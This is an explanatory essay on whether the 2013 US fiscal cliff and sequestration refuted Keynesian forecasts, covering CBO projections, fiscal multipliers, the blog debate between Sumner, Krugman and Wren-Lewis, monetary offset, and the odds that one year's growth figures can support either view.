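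### What was due in January 2013

Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, coined the name "fiscal cliff" in February 2012 for a set of measures that would start around the end of that year unless Congress passed a law to stop them.

Most of the fiscal cliff consisted of tax increases. The income tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were about to expire, along with some smaller ones from the 2009 stimulus. The yearly "patch" to the alternative minimum tax (AMT) had already lapsed. Congress designed the AMT for well-off people who claimed many deductions, but its exemption did not rise with inflation, so without a patch it would have applied to about 27 million more taxpayers. A temporary cut of two percentage points in employees' Social Security payroll tax was ending, as were dozens of smaller tax breaks, and new taxes to pay for health reform were starting.

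On the spending side, emergency benefits for the long-term unemployed were running out, and Medicare's fees to doctors were due to fall by 27 percent, though Congress had overridden such cuts every year since 2003. Automatic across-the-board cuts, known as sequestration, were also due because a committee that Congress set up in 2011 had failed to find at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years.

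In *The “Fiscal Cliff”*, an analysis written for Congress, Gravelle (2013) estimates the whole package at $502 billion for fiscal year 2013, which ran from October 2012 to September 2013. Tax rises made up four-fifths of it. Another $105 billion of deficit reduction would come from changes unrelated to policy.

### Two forecasts for two different laws

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic and budget projections for Congress, normally assumes that current laws stay in place. In most years this makes little difference. In 2012 it meant that the official forecast assumed Congress would let the whole cliff happen. The CBO therefore published a second projection, the "alternative fiscal scenario", in which Congress extended the expiring tax cuts, patched the AMT, kept doctors' fees where they were and cancelled the automatic spending cuts. The payroll tax cut and the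 emergency unemployment benefits still ended in this scenario. These are the figures in the CBO's *An Update to the Budget and Economic Outlook* (2012), published that August:

| | Current law | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in real GDP, end of 2012 to end of 2013 | −0.5 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Unemployment, late 2013 | about 9 percent | about 8 percent |
| Deficit, fiscal 2013 | $641 billion | $1.0 trillion |

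The CBO wrote that conditions under current law "will probably be considered a recession", but it did not say that Congress would let those conditions arise. In *Misguided Fiscal Cliff Fears Pose Challenges to Productive Budget Negotiations*, a comment on an earlier CBO report, the think tank Center on Budget and Policy Priorities had already predicted that policymakers would "almost surely" avoid the worst case. A forecaster who gave the full cliff a 10 percent chance and the alternative scenario a 90 percent chance would have expected growth of 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 1.7, or about 1.5 percent, while firmly believing that the full cliff would cause a recession.

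The 2.2-point gap between the two growth figures comes from multipliers, one for each type of measure. In the CBO's *Economic Effects of Policies Contributing to Fiscal Tightening in 2013* (2012), each dollar of cancelled defence cuts adds about $1.20 to output in 2013. Each dollar of extended income tax cuts adds only about 50 cents, because households save part of the money. The CBO chose its high and low multipliers by judgement to cover most economists' views, and these give a gap of between 0.6 and 3.9 points.

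The CBO also assumed that the Federal Reserve would respond to the full cliff by holding down long-term interest rates, and would do less if Congress cancelled the cliff, so the figures already include some monetary offset. The CBO left out any effect on business confidence because that would have been extremely difficult to quantify. Hagen's model also omitted this effect.

Other forecasters broadly agreed about the cliff. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics expected it to take 3.6 percent off output, Goldman Sachs 4 percent and Morgan Stanley 5 percent, though they didn't all count the same measures. But not every Keynesian model would have given such figures. Gravelle reports average multipliers from seven models, most of them New Keynesian in type, of about 1.55 for government purchases but only 0.23 for taxes on wages. Most households in these models plan far ahead and hardly react to a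 tax change that lasts two years. Since the cliff was mostly tax increases, a forecaster using one of these models might have expected a much milder slowdown, though the match is imperfect because the cliff's tax increases had no end date. A few prominent economists, among them Robert Barro and John Taylor, doubted that fiscal policy had much effect of this kind at all. The full cliff never happened, so we can't use it to judge who was right.

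### The letter from 350 economists

Critics usually quote a shorter and blunter source, *Jobs and Growth, Not Austerity*, a statement that 350 economists signed on 14 November 2012. Robert Borosage and Roger Hickey, who ran a progressive campaign group, wrote it with Robert Kuttner, the founder of a political magazine, according to the press release in Common Dreams' *350 Economists Warn President and Congress* (2012). The statement mainly opposed a "grand bargain", a deal to replace the cliff with other spending cuts. Only one sentence mentions the cliff itself, and it also appears in Politics Down and Dirty's *350 Economists Call On Congress To Invest In Job Growth*. That sentence refers to a "fiscal cliff" with automatic "sequestration" spending cuts that "everyone agrees should be stopped to prevent a double-dip recession".

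The warning gives no numbers or date, and its condition is unclear. If the signers meant the whole cliff, their condition was not met. If they meant only the spending cuts, most of those took effect two months late, and no recession followed. The first reading fits the press release better, since it uses "sequestration" loosely to cover the tax increases as well as the spending cuts. But on the narrower reading, the signers were much gloomier than the CBO, which estimated that the automatic cuts and the cut in doctors' fees together would lower output by about three-quarters of a percent. Subtracting that from the alternative scenario still leaves growth of about 1 percent. On that reading, a critic could fairly blame the signers but would have a weaker case against the model.

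Economists who preferred spending restraint also signed a letter like the Keynesians'. In the National Taxpayers Union's *Fiscal Cliff Tax Hikes Risk Economic Damage*, they told Congress that raising taxes would "likely slow or reverse" the recovery, and they objected to letting the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts expire even for some taxpayers. Congress let the cuts expire for some taxpayers anyway, and the recovery continued. Anyone who counts the 350 economists' letter against Keynes should count this one against its signers too.

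### What Congress did

President Obama signed the American Taxpayer Relief Act on 2 January 2013. The table compares the original cliff, based on Gravelle's figures, with the changes listed in the Congressional Research Service's *The “Fiscal Cliff” and the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012* (2013). Amounts are in billions of dollars for fiscal 2013.

| Measure | Due | What Congress did | Undone |
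|---|---|---|---|
| Income and estate tax cuts, AMT patch | 221 | Kept most of them; raised rates on incomes above $400,000 ($450,000 for couples) | 207 |
| Payroll tax cut | 95 | Let it lapse | 0 |
| Other expiring tax breaks | 65 | Extended most through 2013 | 74 |
| Health-reform taxes | 18 | Let them start | 0 |
| Automatic spending cuts | 65 | Reduced them and postponed them to 1 March | 14 |
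| Emergency unemployment benefits | 26 | Extended them through 2013 | 22 |
| Cut in doctors' Medicare fees | 11 | Cancelled it for a year | 11 |
| Total, with small items and rounding | 502 | | 330 |

Congress appears to have extended more of the smaller tax breaks than were due to end because the two columns of figures come from estimates made months apart. The figures for the automatic cuts count money that agencies would have spent by September 2013. Measured by funding, Congress reduced the cuts for the year from $109 billion to about $85 billion.

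Congress cancelled about two-thirds of the cliff, but the remainder was still large. The end of the payroll tax cut alone raised taxes by $1,000 a year for someone earning $50,000. The measures that took effect also tended to have larger effects on output per dollar than the cancelled ones. Gravelle estimated that the remaining measures would lower output by about 1 percent, or about 2 percent including deficit reduction that did not come from policy changes.

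Whether the Act loosened or tightened the budget depends on the comparison, as the CBO explained in *The “Fiscal Cliff” Deal* (2013). The Act raised deficits compared with what the old law would have produced, but it also raised taxes compared with what people paid in 2012. Each side in the later quarrel chose the comparison that suited it.

### Did Keynesians predict a recession?

In January 2015 the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks the Federal Reserve normally offsets changes in fiscal policy, wrote on the economics site Econlib about the "spectacular implosion of Keynesian economics in 2013". He quoted the 350 economists' warning of a double-dip recession. Within weeks of that warning, Congress raised payroll and income taxes, and it let the spending cuts begin in March 2013, but no recession followed.

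Robert Waldmann, a Keynesian economist, argued in reply in Angry Bear's *2013 and all that II* that official forecasts show what Keynesians expected, because official forecasters use Keynesian models and publish precise numbers. He found that these forecasts did not predict a recession. In May 2012, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York listed "significant fiscal drag" for 2013 but still expected growth. The CBO also expected growth when it updated its forecast in February 2013 to include the new law.

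Waldmann is right about the official forecasts, but some of his evidence is weaker than the rest. Official forecasts from March and May 2013 show little, because by then it was clear that the economy was not collapsing. The New York forecast from 2012 is better evidence, because the forecasters had to guess how much of the cliff Congress would allow. His reply also doesn't defend any individual economist who predicted a recession regardless of what Congress did. A reply to one of his readers, in the comments under the post, understated the actual tax rises by calling them a small fraction of the scheduled ones. By Gravelle's count, nearly a third of the scheduled rises went ahead.

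A week after his first post, Sumner made a stronger argument, again on Econlib. The actual deficit for fiscal 2013 was about $680 billion, close to the $641 billion the CBO had projected for the full cliff, so perhaps the condition was nearly met. Growth over the year was 3.1 percent on the figures available in early 2015, higher than the CBO had projected even in its alternative scenario.

But the deficit is a poor measure of what Congress did, because it also depends on incomes, tax receipts and other things. The Act on its own should have raised the 2013 deficit to about $970 billion. The CBO's projected fall in the deficit under the old law shrank from $560 billion to $487 billion in August and then to $448 billion in November, although Congress had changed nothing. Sumner concedes that economists should adjust deficits for the state of the economy but doubts that this would change the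 picture much. The CBO's revisions give him some support, since it cut its estimate of the cliff's effect from 3.9 to 2.9 percent of output mainly because the projected fall in the deficit had become smaller. Forecasters whose own estimates depend that much on the size of the deficit can't dismiss it when a critic brings it up.

Sumner's comparison with the alternative scenario does not depend on the deficit. He describes that scenario as a forecast for an economy with no austerity, which is not quite right, because the payroll tax cut ended in that scenario as it did under the enacted policy. The enacted policy was therefore closer to the alternative scenario than to the full cliff, and growth was well above both forecasts.

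### The forecasts that can be scored

A fair test can use either a forecast that the CBO remade after the law changed or the same model run with the enacted policy. The Century Foundation's *The Budget Deal's Labor Market Deterioration* used the second method, putting the new law into the CBO's August projection.

A rough version can be calculated from the effects that the CBO published before Congress acted. It starts with growth of −0.5 percent under the full cliff. Extending the expiring tax cuts for all but high earners adds 1.3 points. The CBO did not publish separate effects for the remaining items, but dividing up its combined figures gives about 0.2 points for unemployment benefits and another 0.2 for doctors' fees and the smaller, later spending cuts. This brings growth to about 1.2 percent.

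Starting from a forecast with almost no cliff gives nearly the same number. Cancelling almost everything would have added 2.9 points to the −0.5, for growth of 2.4 percent. *The Economic Effects of Avoiding (Much of) the Fiscal Cliff*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, estimates the contraction still left after the Act at about 1¼ percent and reports that the CBO confirmed this figure. Subtracting that leaves growth of about 1.15 percent, compared with 1.3 percent in the CBO's revised forecast, as quoted by Waldmann.

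The models therefore implied slow growth under the policy that Congress enacted, so the condition for that forecast was met. Growth was faster by both Sumner's figure of 3.1 percent over the year and the 2.2 percent that Waldmann quotes for 2013 as a whole compared with 2012. Waldmann calls the difference "an anomaly", which seems fair. It could mean that the CBO's multipliers were too high, that the Federal Reserve offset more than the CBO had allowed for, or that the CBO was too pessimistic about the rest of the economy.

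## What would have happened otherwise? The budget sequestration of 2013

The automatic spending cuts began on 1 March 2013, and this time Congress let them go ahead. They took $85 billion from agencies that had only seven months of the fiscal year left. Over those months, this cut the affected defence programmes by about 13 percent and other affected programmes by 9 percent, according to Taylor and Klingler's *Fiscal Contraction and Economic Expansion* (2016). Keynesians who forecast harm from the sequestration therefore can't say that the policy never happened, but they can still claim that the economy would have grown faster without it.

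To test that claim, split growth into two parts:

$$g = b - e$$

A growth forecast can be wrong about how fast the economy would have grown without fiscal tightening, about how much the tightening reduced growth, or about both, but statisticians measure only actual growth. In February 2013 the CBO forecast growth of 1.4 percent. It expected growth of about 2.9 percent without any fiscal tightening and thought the tightening would subtract 1.5 percentage points. Growth over the year was 3.1 percent, on the figures available in early 2015. That figure is consistent with the CBO's estimate of the effect, in which case the economy would have grown 4.6 percent without the tightening. It is also consistent with no effect, in which case the CBO underestimated growth without the tightening by only 0.2 points.

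### The estimates of February 2013

The most useful forecast of the sequester's own effect came from Macroeconomic Advisers, a private forecasting firm. The economist Menzie Chinn quotes it in Econbrowser's *Keynesian Cassandras* and describes the firm's model as closer to older Keynesian models than to New Keynesian ones. The firm expected growth of 2.6 percent in 2013 and 3.3 percent in 2014 without the sequester, and 2.0 and 3.4 percent with it. Growth in 2014 would be slightly higher with the sequester because investors would expect the Federal Reserve to wait longer before raising interest rates. The firm also expected the sequester to reduce employment by about 700,000 jobs by the end of 2014 and raise unemployment by a quarter of a point, to 7.4 percent. It called the impact "not catastrophic".

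These numbers imply an ordinary multiplier. The $85 billion cut was a little over half a percent of GDP, so the multiplier would have to be about 1.1 for the cut to take 0.6 points off growth. The implied multiplier is somewhat higher, because agencies would have spent part of the money after the fiscal year ended.

The CBO's estimate of 1.5 points covered all the federal tightening, including the January tax rises. *Economic Growth Is Likely to Be Slow in 2013 and Pick Up* (Elmendorf 2013) attributes about 1¼ points to the automatic cuts, the end of the payroll tax cut and the higher tax rates on large incomes, with spending and taxes each responsible for about half. That puts the sequester at roughly 0.6 points, the same as Macroeconomic Advisers' figure. Smaller measures made up the other quarter of a point. The CBO's 1.4 percent growth forecast, a tenth of a point higher than the figure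 Waldmann quoted, covers the last quarter of 2012 to the last quarter of 2013. Elmendorf, the CBO's director, acknowledged that this forecast was well below the private average and attributed the gap to different assumptions about policy.

Tyson (2013), in *America's sequestered recovery*, put the sequester's effect at half a point or more, with at least a million jobs lost, and the combined effect of the sequester and the January tax rises at about 1¼ points. Laura Tyson, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, thought the usual multipliers were too small for 2013. They are based on the assumption that the economy is close to full employment and that interest rates will fall when the government cuts spending. In 2013 many workers were idle, and the Federal Reserve's short-term rate was already near zero.

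Some forecasts were much gloomier. Taylor and Klingler quote the think tank Third Way, which expected 1.9 million fewer jobs by the end of 2014. A *New York Times* article warned that the cuts could bring back recession. In contrast, a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece quoted by Taylor and Klingler said that the sequester would help the economy by leaving more capital for private investment, but it gave no number to compare with the outcome.

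Federal Reserve officials barely changed their growth forecasts for 2013. In December 2012 most of them expected growth of 2.3 to 3.0 percent. The range was 2.3 to 2.8 percent in March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2013), and 2.3 to 2.6 percent by June, when the cuts were in force. The officials had evidently allowed for some fiscal tightening from the start. Actual growth was 3.1 percent, above all three ranges, though the most optimistic official had forecast 3.2 percent in December.

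### Two growth figures for one year

Published figures for US economic growth in 2013 differ because the Commerce Department revises its estimates repeatedly and economists measure a year's growth in two ways.

| Estimates current in | First quarter of 2013, annual rate | 2013 as a whole against 2012 | Last quarter of 2012 to last quarter of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 2.5 | | |
| Spring 2014 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
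| January 2015 | | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The spring 2014 row uses Taylor and Klingler's quarterly figures, which compound to 2.6. The department has revised the series again since 2015, so a table downloaded today will show slightly different numbers.

The two measures of growth also give different comparisons of 2013 with 2012, though both sets of figures are correct. Simon Wren-Lewis, a British Keynesian economist, had written that growth was 2.3 percent in 2012 and 2.2 percent in 2013. In January 2015 Sumner complained on Econlib that Wren-Lewis had used the wrong measure, and that growth from fourth quarter to fourth quarter had nearly doubled in the year of austerity, from 1.67 to 3.13 percent.

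Annual growth compares the average level of output over 2013 with the average level over 2012. In terms of quarterly growth rates q, all at annual rates, this works out as approximately

$$g_{2013} \approx \frac{q_2 + 2q_3 + 3q_4 + 4q'_1 + 3q'_2 + 2q'_3 + q'_4}{16}$$

where the rates with a prime belong to 2013 and the others to 2012. More than a third of the weight is on growth that took place in 2012. The last quarter of 2012, when the economy grew by only 0.1 percent, has three times the weight of the last quarter of 2013. The fourth-quarter measure leaves out 2012 and gives each quarter of 2013 the same weight.

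Sumner's measure is better for a policy that starts on 1 January, as the payroll tax rise did, but it depends heavily on the starting quarter. In the comments under a later Econlib post, the policy writer Mike Konczal pointed out that military spending had already dropped in the last quarter of 2012, which lowered the starting point, and that the sequester began only in March. He suggested moving the comparison forward by one quarter. On Taylor and Klingler's figures, this cuts growth from 2.6 to about 1.7 percent, because it replaces the weak first quarter of 2013 with the even weaker first quarter of 2014, when output fell in a harsh winter. Sumner replied that his side passed this test too, "just not as easily", and that the job figures showed a very small acceleration and certainly no slowdown. That is a fair summary, but it describes much less than a near doubling of growth.

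### The test that Krugman announced

In late April 2013, when the first estimate of growth for the new year came out, Konczal wrote in the *Washington Post* that the country was watching a rare nationwide economic experiment. The Federal Reserve had started a third round of large bond purchases, known as QE3, in September 2012 and had promised to keep interest rates low, while Congress was raising taxes and cutting spending. Weak growth would support the Keynesians, while strong growth would support the market monetarists, a group that includes Sumner and David Beckworth. Market monetarists hold that a central bank can control total spending even when its interest rate is at zero, so it can cancel the effects of fiscal policy.

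The Keynesian economist Paul Krugman wrote on 28 April that "we are in effect getting a test of the market monetarist view", and that the results weren't looking good for the monetarists. He added that in practice the Federal Reserve could not make up for fiscal tightening in a depressed economy. Beckworth had agreed at the time that the year would be a natural experiment. He reprints Krugman's passage in *Paul Krugman Plugs Market Monetarism* (Macro Market Musings, 2014).

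Krugman was judging by the first estimate for a single quarter. David Glasner replied the next day, in Uneasy Money's *They Come not to Praise Market Monetarism, but to Bury It* (2013), that the figures were preliminary. Facts and Other Stubborn Things' *The only thing missing from this "major, nationwide economic experiment"* (2013) complained that the "experiment" had no control group and thought it too early to conclude anything. This objection was right, and the blogger made it before anyone knew the result, when it favoured neither side.

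Growth then picked up. In January 2014 Sumner wrote on Econlib (2014) that market monetarism had "easily passed the test". Krugman now said that American austerity had been small enough for other influences to offset it over a single year. In June 2015 he went further, saying in a passage that Econlib reprints that he should have realised the sequester was not very big. It reduced the deficit by $68 billion in its first year, or 0.4 percent of GDP.

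Krugman's arithmetic was sound. With a multiplier of 1.5, a cut of 0.4 percent of GDP takes 0.6 points off growth, as Macroeconomic Advisers had estimated from the start. But he already knew about that estimate in February 2013, when he wrote that the sequester would probably eliminate "only" about 700,000 jobs. He should not have called the year a test in April, because revisions to a quarterly growth rate can be larger than 0.6 points. Sumner reasonably asked whether Krugman would also have called off the test if there had been a recession. The economist Russ Roberts complained more generally that Krugman remembers the other influences on an economy only when a result goes against him, though Roberts admitted that everybody does this.

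### What the critics claimed

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in late 2014 that Keynesians had "predicted disaster" from the sequester and that the recovery had then sped up. A few days later, Cochrane (2014) made the same charge in *Sequester and vortex redux*, saying that Keynesians, and Krugman especially, had forecast a new recession, whereas growth rose and unemployment fell surprisingly fast. The quotations in the post do not quite support this. The warning of recession comes from the *New York Times* article. Krugman's own line is about a loss of 700,000 jobs over nearly two years, which would be a slowdown rather than a recession, because the country was adding more than that every half year.

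In the same post, Cochrane says he has always maintained that a model must exist on paper or in a computer so that anybody can work out its predictions, and that judging theories by what pundits say is "completely meaningless". He admits to breaking this rule just this once, giving in to a "grumpy temptation". The rule is a good one, and under it we should examine the forecasts of the CBO and Macroeconomic Advisers.

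Taylor and Klingler offer the fullest case. They compare the 18 months before the sequester with the 18 months after it:

- Unemployment fell by 1.1 points before and by 1.6 points after, to 5.9 percent.
- Industrial production rose 5.5 percent before and 5.6 percent after.
- The CBO expected an unemployment rate of 8 percent at the end of 2013, and the actual rate was 6.7 percent.

They also report that only one federal employee lost a job because of the cuts, that no agency sent staff home without pay for more than six days, and that fewer than a quarter of 48 official warnings about public services, collected by the *Washington Post*, came true. The warnings are some evidence of how government agencies defend their budgets, but they have little bearing on Keynes because none of them came from a macroeconomic model.

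The comparison of unemployment rates is more serious, and the CBO's miss of 1.3 points is large. But most of that miss cannot come from overestimating the sequester's effect. Macroeconomic Advisers expected 7.4 percent unemployment at the end of 2014 and attributed only a quarter of a point to the sequester. In October 2014 the rate was already 5.9 percent. Even without the sequester's predicted effect, the firm's forecast would have been well over a point too high, so most of its error came from misjudging the recovery or the labour market.

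Two slips weaken the paper. Its conclusion says that the sequester "was to cause" growth 1.5 points slower, but that was the CBO's figure for all the tightening, of which the sequester was less than half. The paper also compares the CBO's forecast of 1.4 percent with growth of 1.9 percent and finds a miss of half a point, but the forecast uses the fourth-quarter measure and the 1.9 is the annual one. By the fourth-quarter measure in Taylor and Klingler's own data, the forecast was 1.2 points too low, which supports their case more strongly than the miss they reported.

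Comparing the 18 months before the cuts with the 18 months after gives a guess at b, the growth that would have happened anyway. It assumes that without the cuts the second period would have been like the first, which is doubtful in a recovery from a financial crisis, with house prices rising and families nearly done paying off their debts. The CBO assumed that the recovery would speed up. It forecast growth of 2.9 percent without tightening, compared with 1.6 percent during 2012 in the data of March 2013.

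### Chinn's check and Wren-Lewis's calculation

Chinn answered Cowen by comparing Macroeconomic Advisers' February 2013 forecast with the actual figures. The firm had forecast that growth would average 2.20 percent a year over the eight quarters from the end of 2012 to the third quarter of 2014. Growth actually averaged 2.37 percent, according to the data available in late 2014. Chinn also noted that the firm had forecast faster growth in 2014 than in 2013 both with and without the sequester, so the speedup is not evidence against its model.

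This refutes the claim that Keynesian forecasters predicted disaster, but it is much weaker evidence that the sequester slowed growth. The firm's two forecasts differ by 0.6 points in 2013 and by 0.1 points in the opposite direction in 2014, or about a quarter of a point a year over the eight quarters. Its forecast without the sequester must therefore have averaged about 2.46 percent. Actual growth was 2.37 percent, slightly closer to that figure than to the 2.20 percent forecast with the sequester. The latter forecast missed by only 0.17 points, which is very accurate for growth (g) but doesn't establish the sequester's effect (e).

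The forecast may also have been lucky. A reader of Chinn's blog listed the firm's February growth forecasts for each year from 2008 to 2014. The one for 2011 was 4.3 percent, but the economy grew by 1.7 percent. Even without 2008, which nearly everybody got wrong, the firm's typical error in that list is about 1.2 percentage points, twice the effect it was trying to predict.

In *The big picture* (Mainly Macro, 2015), Wren-Lewis tested the Keynesian view of austerity by working backwards from actual growth. If that view were badly wrong, the calculation should give an absurd figure for growth without austerity. He assumed a multiplier of 2 that acts at once and asked how fast the economy would have grown if government consumption and investment had not fallen. He calculated that growth in 2013 would have been 3.7 percent, compared with the actual 2.2 percent. He chose a high multiplier to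 make the test hard, and he considered 3.7 percent unremarkable for a country recovering from a deep recession with interest rates still at zero.

The calculation shows, as he intended, that 2013 does not refute a multiplier of 2. But it doesn't refute a multiplier of 1 or 0 either, since those imply equally believable growth rates of 2.95 and 2.2 percent without the fiscal tightening. The result also depends on his choice of growth figure. Adding the same 1.5 points to Sumner's 3.13 percent gives 4.6 percent, the same number the CBO's estimate gives. American growth has been that fast after deep recessions, but few people were forecasting it in 2013.

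The two men then argued about how much austerity there had been and when it started. Sumner dated it from 1 January 2013. Wren-Lewis replied with a graph of government consumption and investment, which had been falling steadily since well before then. Sumner objected that this series leaves out taxes and benefit payments, which made up most of the tightening in 2013, and that the deficit had dropped by $500 billion in calendar year 2013. Wren-Lewis defended his choice, arguing that households can offset a tax rise by saving less, while a cut in government purchases lowers output directly.

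A reader of Sumner's posted International Monetary Fund figures for the US budget balance, excluding interest payments, as a share of GDP. The raw balance improved by 1.3 percentage points in 2012 and 2.7 points in 2013, which suggests exceptional austerity in 2013. After the Fund's adjustment for the state of the economy, the improvements are 1.6 and 1.4 points. If the adjusted figures are right, policy tightened about equally in both years, and a Keynesian had no reason to expect slower growth in 2013 than in 2012. Sumner called this a good observation but pointed out that such a large adjustment makes sense only if the economy improved sharply in 2013, which his opponents had been denying.

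The experiment is also hard to date, which is a bigger problem for models with rational expectations than for Keynesian ones. In those models people react when they learn of a future cut, and little happens on the day it takes effect. Congress had written the automatic cuts into law in August 2011. The economist Brad DeLong, whose argument Noah Smith repeats on Noahpinion (2014), pointed out that 2013 was a test only if policy departed from what people already expected, and it is hard to say whether it did. Macroeconomic Advisers put the odds of the sequester at close to 50 percent ten days before it began. If businesses thought the same, about half of the news had arrived before the experiment started.

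### Why households spent more

Wren-Lewis thinks private spending kept growing while taxes rose because households saved less. In June 2014, he wrote on Mainly Macro that American households had saved at least 5.5 percent of their income since 2009 but only 4.5 percent in 2013. In his view, they were finishing a long effort to pay off debts after the crash, and this happened to coincide with the austerity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that US output was about 3.5 percent below normal in 2013, much the same as in 2012. With so much spare capacity and households saving less, he reasoned, growth should have been very strong. He took growth of only about 2 percent as a sign that fiscal policy was holding it back.

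He conceded that the tightening might have lowered the saving rate, and that possibility deserves more weight than he gave it. The end of the payroll tax cut took $95 billion from workers in the nine months to September 2013, roughly 1 percent of households' after-tax income. If they had kept their spending the same and paid all of the tax out of savings, the saving rate would have dropped by about a point, as it did. Friedman's theory predicts much the same for any temporary tax change, and everyone knew the payroll tax cut was temporary when Congress passed it. So the fall in saving may have been a coincidence that hid the damage, or it may be the reason there was little damage. National totals cannot show which explanation is right. That would take records of what individual families did when their take-home pay shrank.

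Wren-Lewis's comparison with the euro area has the same weakness. The euro countries tightened fiscal policy slightly more than the United States in 2012 and considerably less in 2013, yet the US economy grew in both years and theirs shrank. He explains 2012 by the euro's debt crisis and by the European Central Bank, which had raised its interest rate from 1 to 1.5 percent in 2011 and did not buy bonds on the Federal Reserve's scale. For 2013 he points to exports, which added 1.5 points to the euro area's output in 2012 but only half a point in 2013. Each explanation is reasonable, but he used different ones for different years and found them after seeing the results, which one of his readers called curve fitting.

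### Monetary offset

The strongest alternative explanation is Sumner's, which is monetary offset. A central bank that targets inflation or the growth of total spending will try to cancel any effect the government has on demand. Sumner says on Econlib that New Keynesians considered this fairly uncontroversial as late as 2007. If Congress cuts $85 billion, the Federal Reserve expects lower spending and inflation, so it makes credit cheaper, and households and firms borrow and spend more until demand is back where it was. A multiplier estimated from this economy will be near zero, even though the government's cut reduced demand before the central bank acted.

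Normally the bank does this by lowering its short-term interest rate. In 2013 that rate was already about zero, so Krugman and Tyson expected the cuts to hurt. Sumner replied that the bank could still do it by buying bonds and making promises about future interest rates.

Evidence beyond the growth figure also supports Sumner's view. When Ben Bernanke indicated in 2013 that the bond purchases would end, markets moved sharply. DeLong wrote in Equitable Growth's *The Relative Efficacy of Fiscal and Monetary Policy* (2014) that he was "damned" if he could see why market monetarists were claiming victory, but he granted that markets should not have reacted this way if only fiscal policy mattered at a zero interest rate. Sumner also noted that by 2015 the Federal Reserve was talking about raising rates, so it had evidently not run out of ways to loosen policy.

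Konczal countered Sumner by pointing out that inflation stayed below the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target. Wren-Lewis added that inflation across the advanced economies was under 1.5 percent in 2013 and 2014 and was heading for zero in 2015. If central banks could have produced as much demand as they liked, they seem to have deliberately chosen weak growth, which Wren-Lewis found harder to believe each month. But Sumner's position does not require central banks to choose well, and he had been accusing them of choosing badly for years.

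Timing is a second difficulty. Sumner says the austerity turned out larger than the Federal Reserve had expected when it adopted its new policy in late 2012, which he thinks made the test harder for his side. But the Fed could not plan to offset cuts it didn't foresee, and it next talked about buying fewer bonds. One reply is that part of the policy adjusted automatically, because the Fed had promised to keep its rate near zero until unemployment came down. If the cuts had kept unemployment high, rates would have stayed low for longer.

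Sumner's claim to victory also has a gap. In *Brad DeLong hasn't done his homework* (2014), on The Money Illusion, he calls market monetarists "the only group to have been right about 2013". But monetary offset alone doesn't predict a growth rate. It implies that e is about zero and leaves b open, so anyone checking the claim has to take a value for b from someone else. The CBO's 2.9 percent is close to the 3.1 percent growth rate, which fits Sumner's claim well, but the CBO figure comes from the forecasters he was criticising.

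Even if Sumner is right, the result does not support the view that demand does not matter. Offset works only because total spending affects output and a central bank can change total spending. Sumner agrees that government purchases raised output and cut unemployment during the Second World War, and he says Krugman agrees that fiscal policy would be ineffective if interest rates were above zero. Their remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns what a central bank can do when its rate is at zero. In *Mike Konczal* (The Money Illusion, 2013), Sumner describes the sequestration as a test of one part of the monetarist model.

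Taylor and Klingler prefer other explanations. They suggest that government spending above about 17.5 percent of GDP crowds out private spending, so cuts towards that level help the economy, and that smaller deficits make consumers more confident. Their evidence for the confidence effect is that an index of consumer sentiment rose after Congress passed the cuts into law in August 2011. The index was at its lowest since November 2008 when the law passed. They say this was very likely because people feared that the government would default on its debt, a threat the same law removed. They also accept that the Federal Reserve may have helped.

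### How much one year can tell us

Suppose everyone had agreed on definitions, and growth in 2013 had exactly matched a forecast that assumed the cuts had no effect. How strongly that should count against the Keynesians depends on how far growth normally differs from a good forecast.

The CBO's two-year forecasts of real growth from 1980 to 2021 had a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 1.3 percentage points, according to CBO (2023). The edition current in early 2013, CBO (2013), gave 1.4. Growth in a single year is harder to forecast than the two-year average these figures cover. CBO (2026) gives growth in 2026 a two-thirds chance of falling between 0.5 and 3.9 percent, which is 1.7 points either way.

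If errors follow the usual bell curve with a typical size of σ, the probability of an error x is proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²). Take the 0.6-point effect that Macroeconomic Advisers forecast for the sequester. If growth comes in at 2.6 percent, the "no effect" forecast has an error of zero and the Keynesian forecast has an error of 0.6. The ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.6^2}{2 \times 1.3^2}\right) = \exp(0.107) \approx 1.1$$

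So the outcome is only 1.1 times as likely if the cuts did nothing as it is if they did what the firm said. The same sum for the CBO's 1.5-point effect gives 1.9. The larger error sizes make the evidence weaker still:

| Typical forecast error | Odds for "no effect" over a 0.6-point effect | Odds for "no effect" over a 1.5-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 points | 1.1 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 1.4 points | 1.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
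| 1.7 points | 1.06 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

With σ at 1.3 and the CBO's pair of forecasts, 1.4 and 2.9 percent, Sumner's growth figure of 3.13 percent gives odds of 2.4 to 1 in favor of no effect. The 2.6 percent in the spring 2014 data gives 1.5 to 1. At 2.4 to 1, an economist who began the year 90 percent sure of the CBO's effect, and 10 percent sure that there was none, should have ended it about 80 percent sure of the effect. Someone with no opinion should have moved to about 70 percent for no effect. Both are real changes of mind, but much smaller than anyone in the argument was asking for. For odds of 20 to 1, growth would have had to reach about 5.5 percent.

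The same method gives some support to the *Wall Street Journal* piece. If the cuts had *raised* growth by 0.6 points, Macroeconomic Advisers' figures would imply growth of 3.2 percent. Actual growth of 3.13 percent favours a 0.6-point increase over no effect by 1.09 to 1.

The bell curve is only an approximation, and some of the CBO's past errors arose because it must assume that laws will not change. The effect could also have been between zero and the 1.5 points the CBO expected. An effect half that size, for example, would have fitted the 2013 outcome nearly as well as zero.

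### More countries, less noise

One year in one country provides little evidence, so it helps to look at more episodes. If each had errors of 1.3 points and they were independent of one another, it would take about 28 episodes to get odds of 20 to 1 on a 0.6-point effect, and five for a 1.5-point effect. Economists can learn more by also using the differences between countries, since some cut a lot and others hardly at all. They can plot each country's growth, or the error in its growth forecast, against the size of its tightening, and the slope of the fitted line estimates the multiplier.

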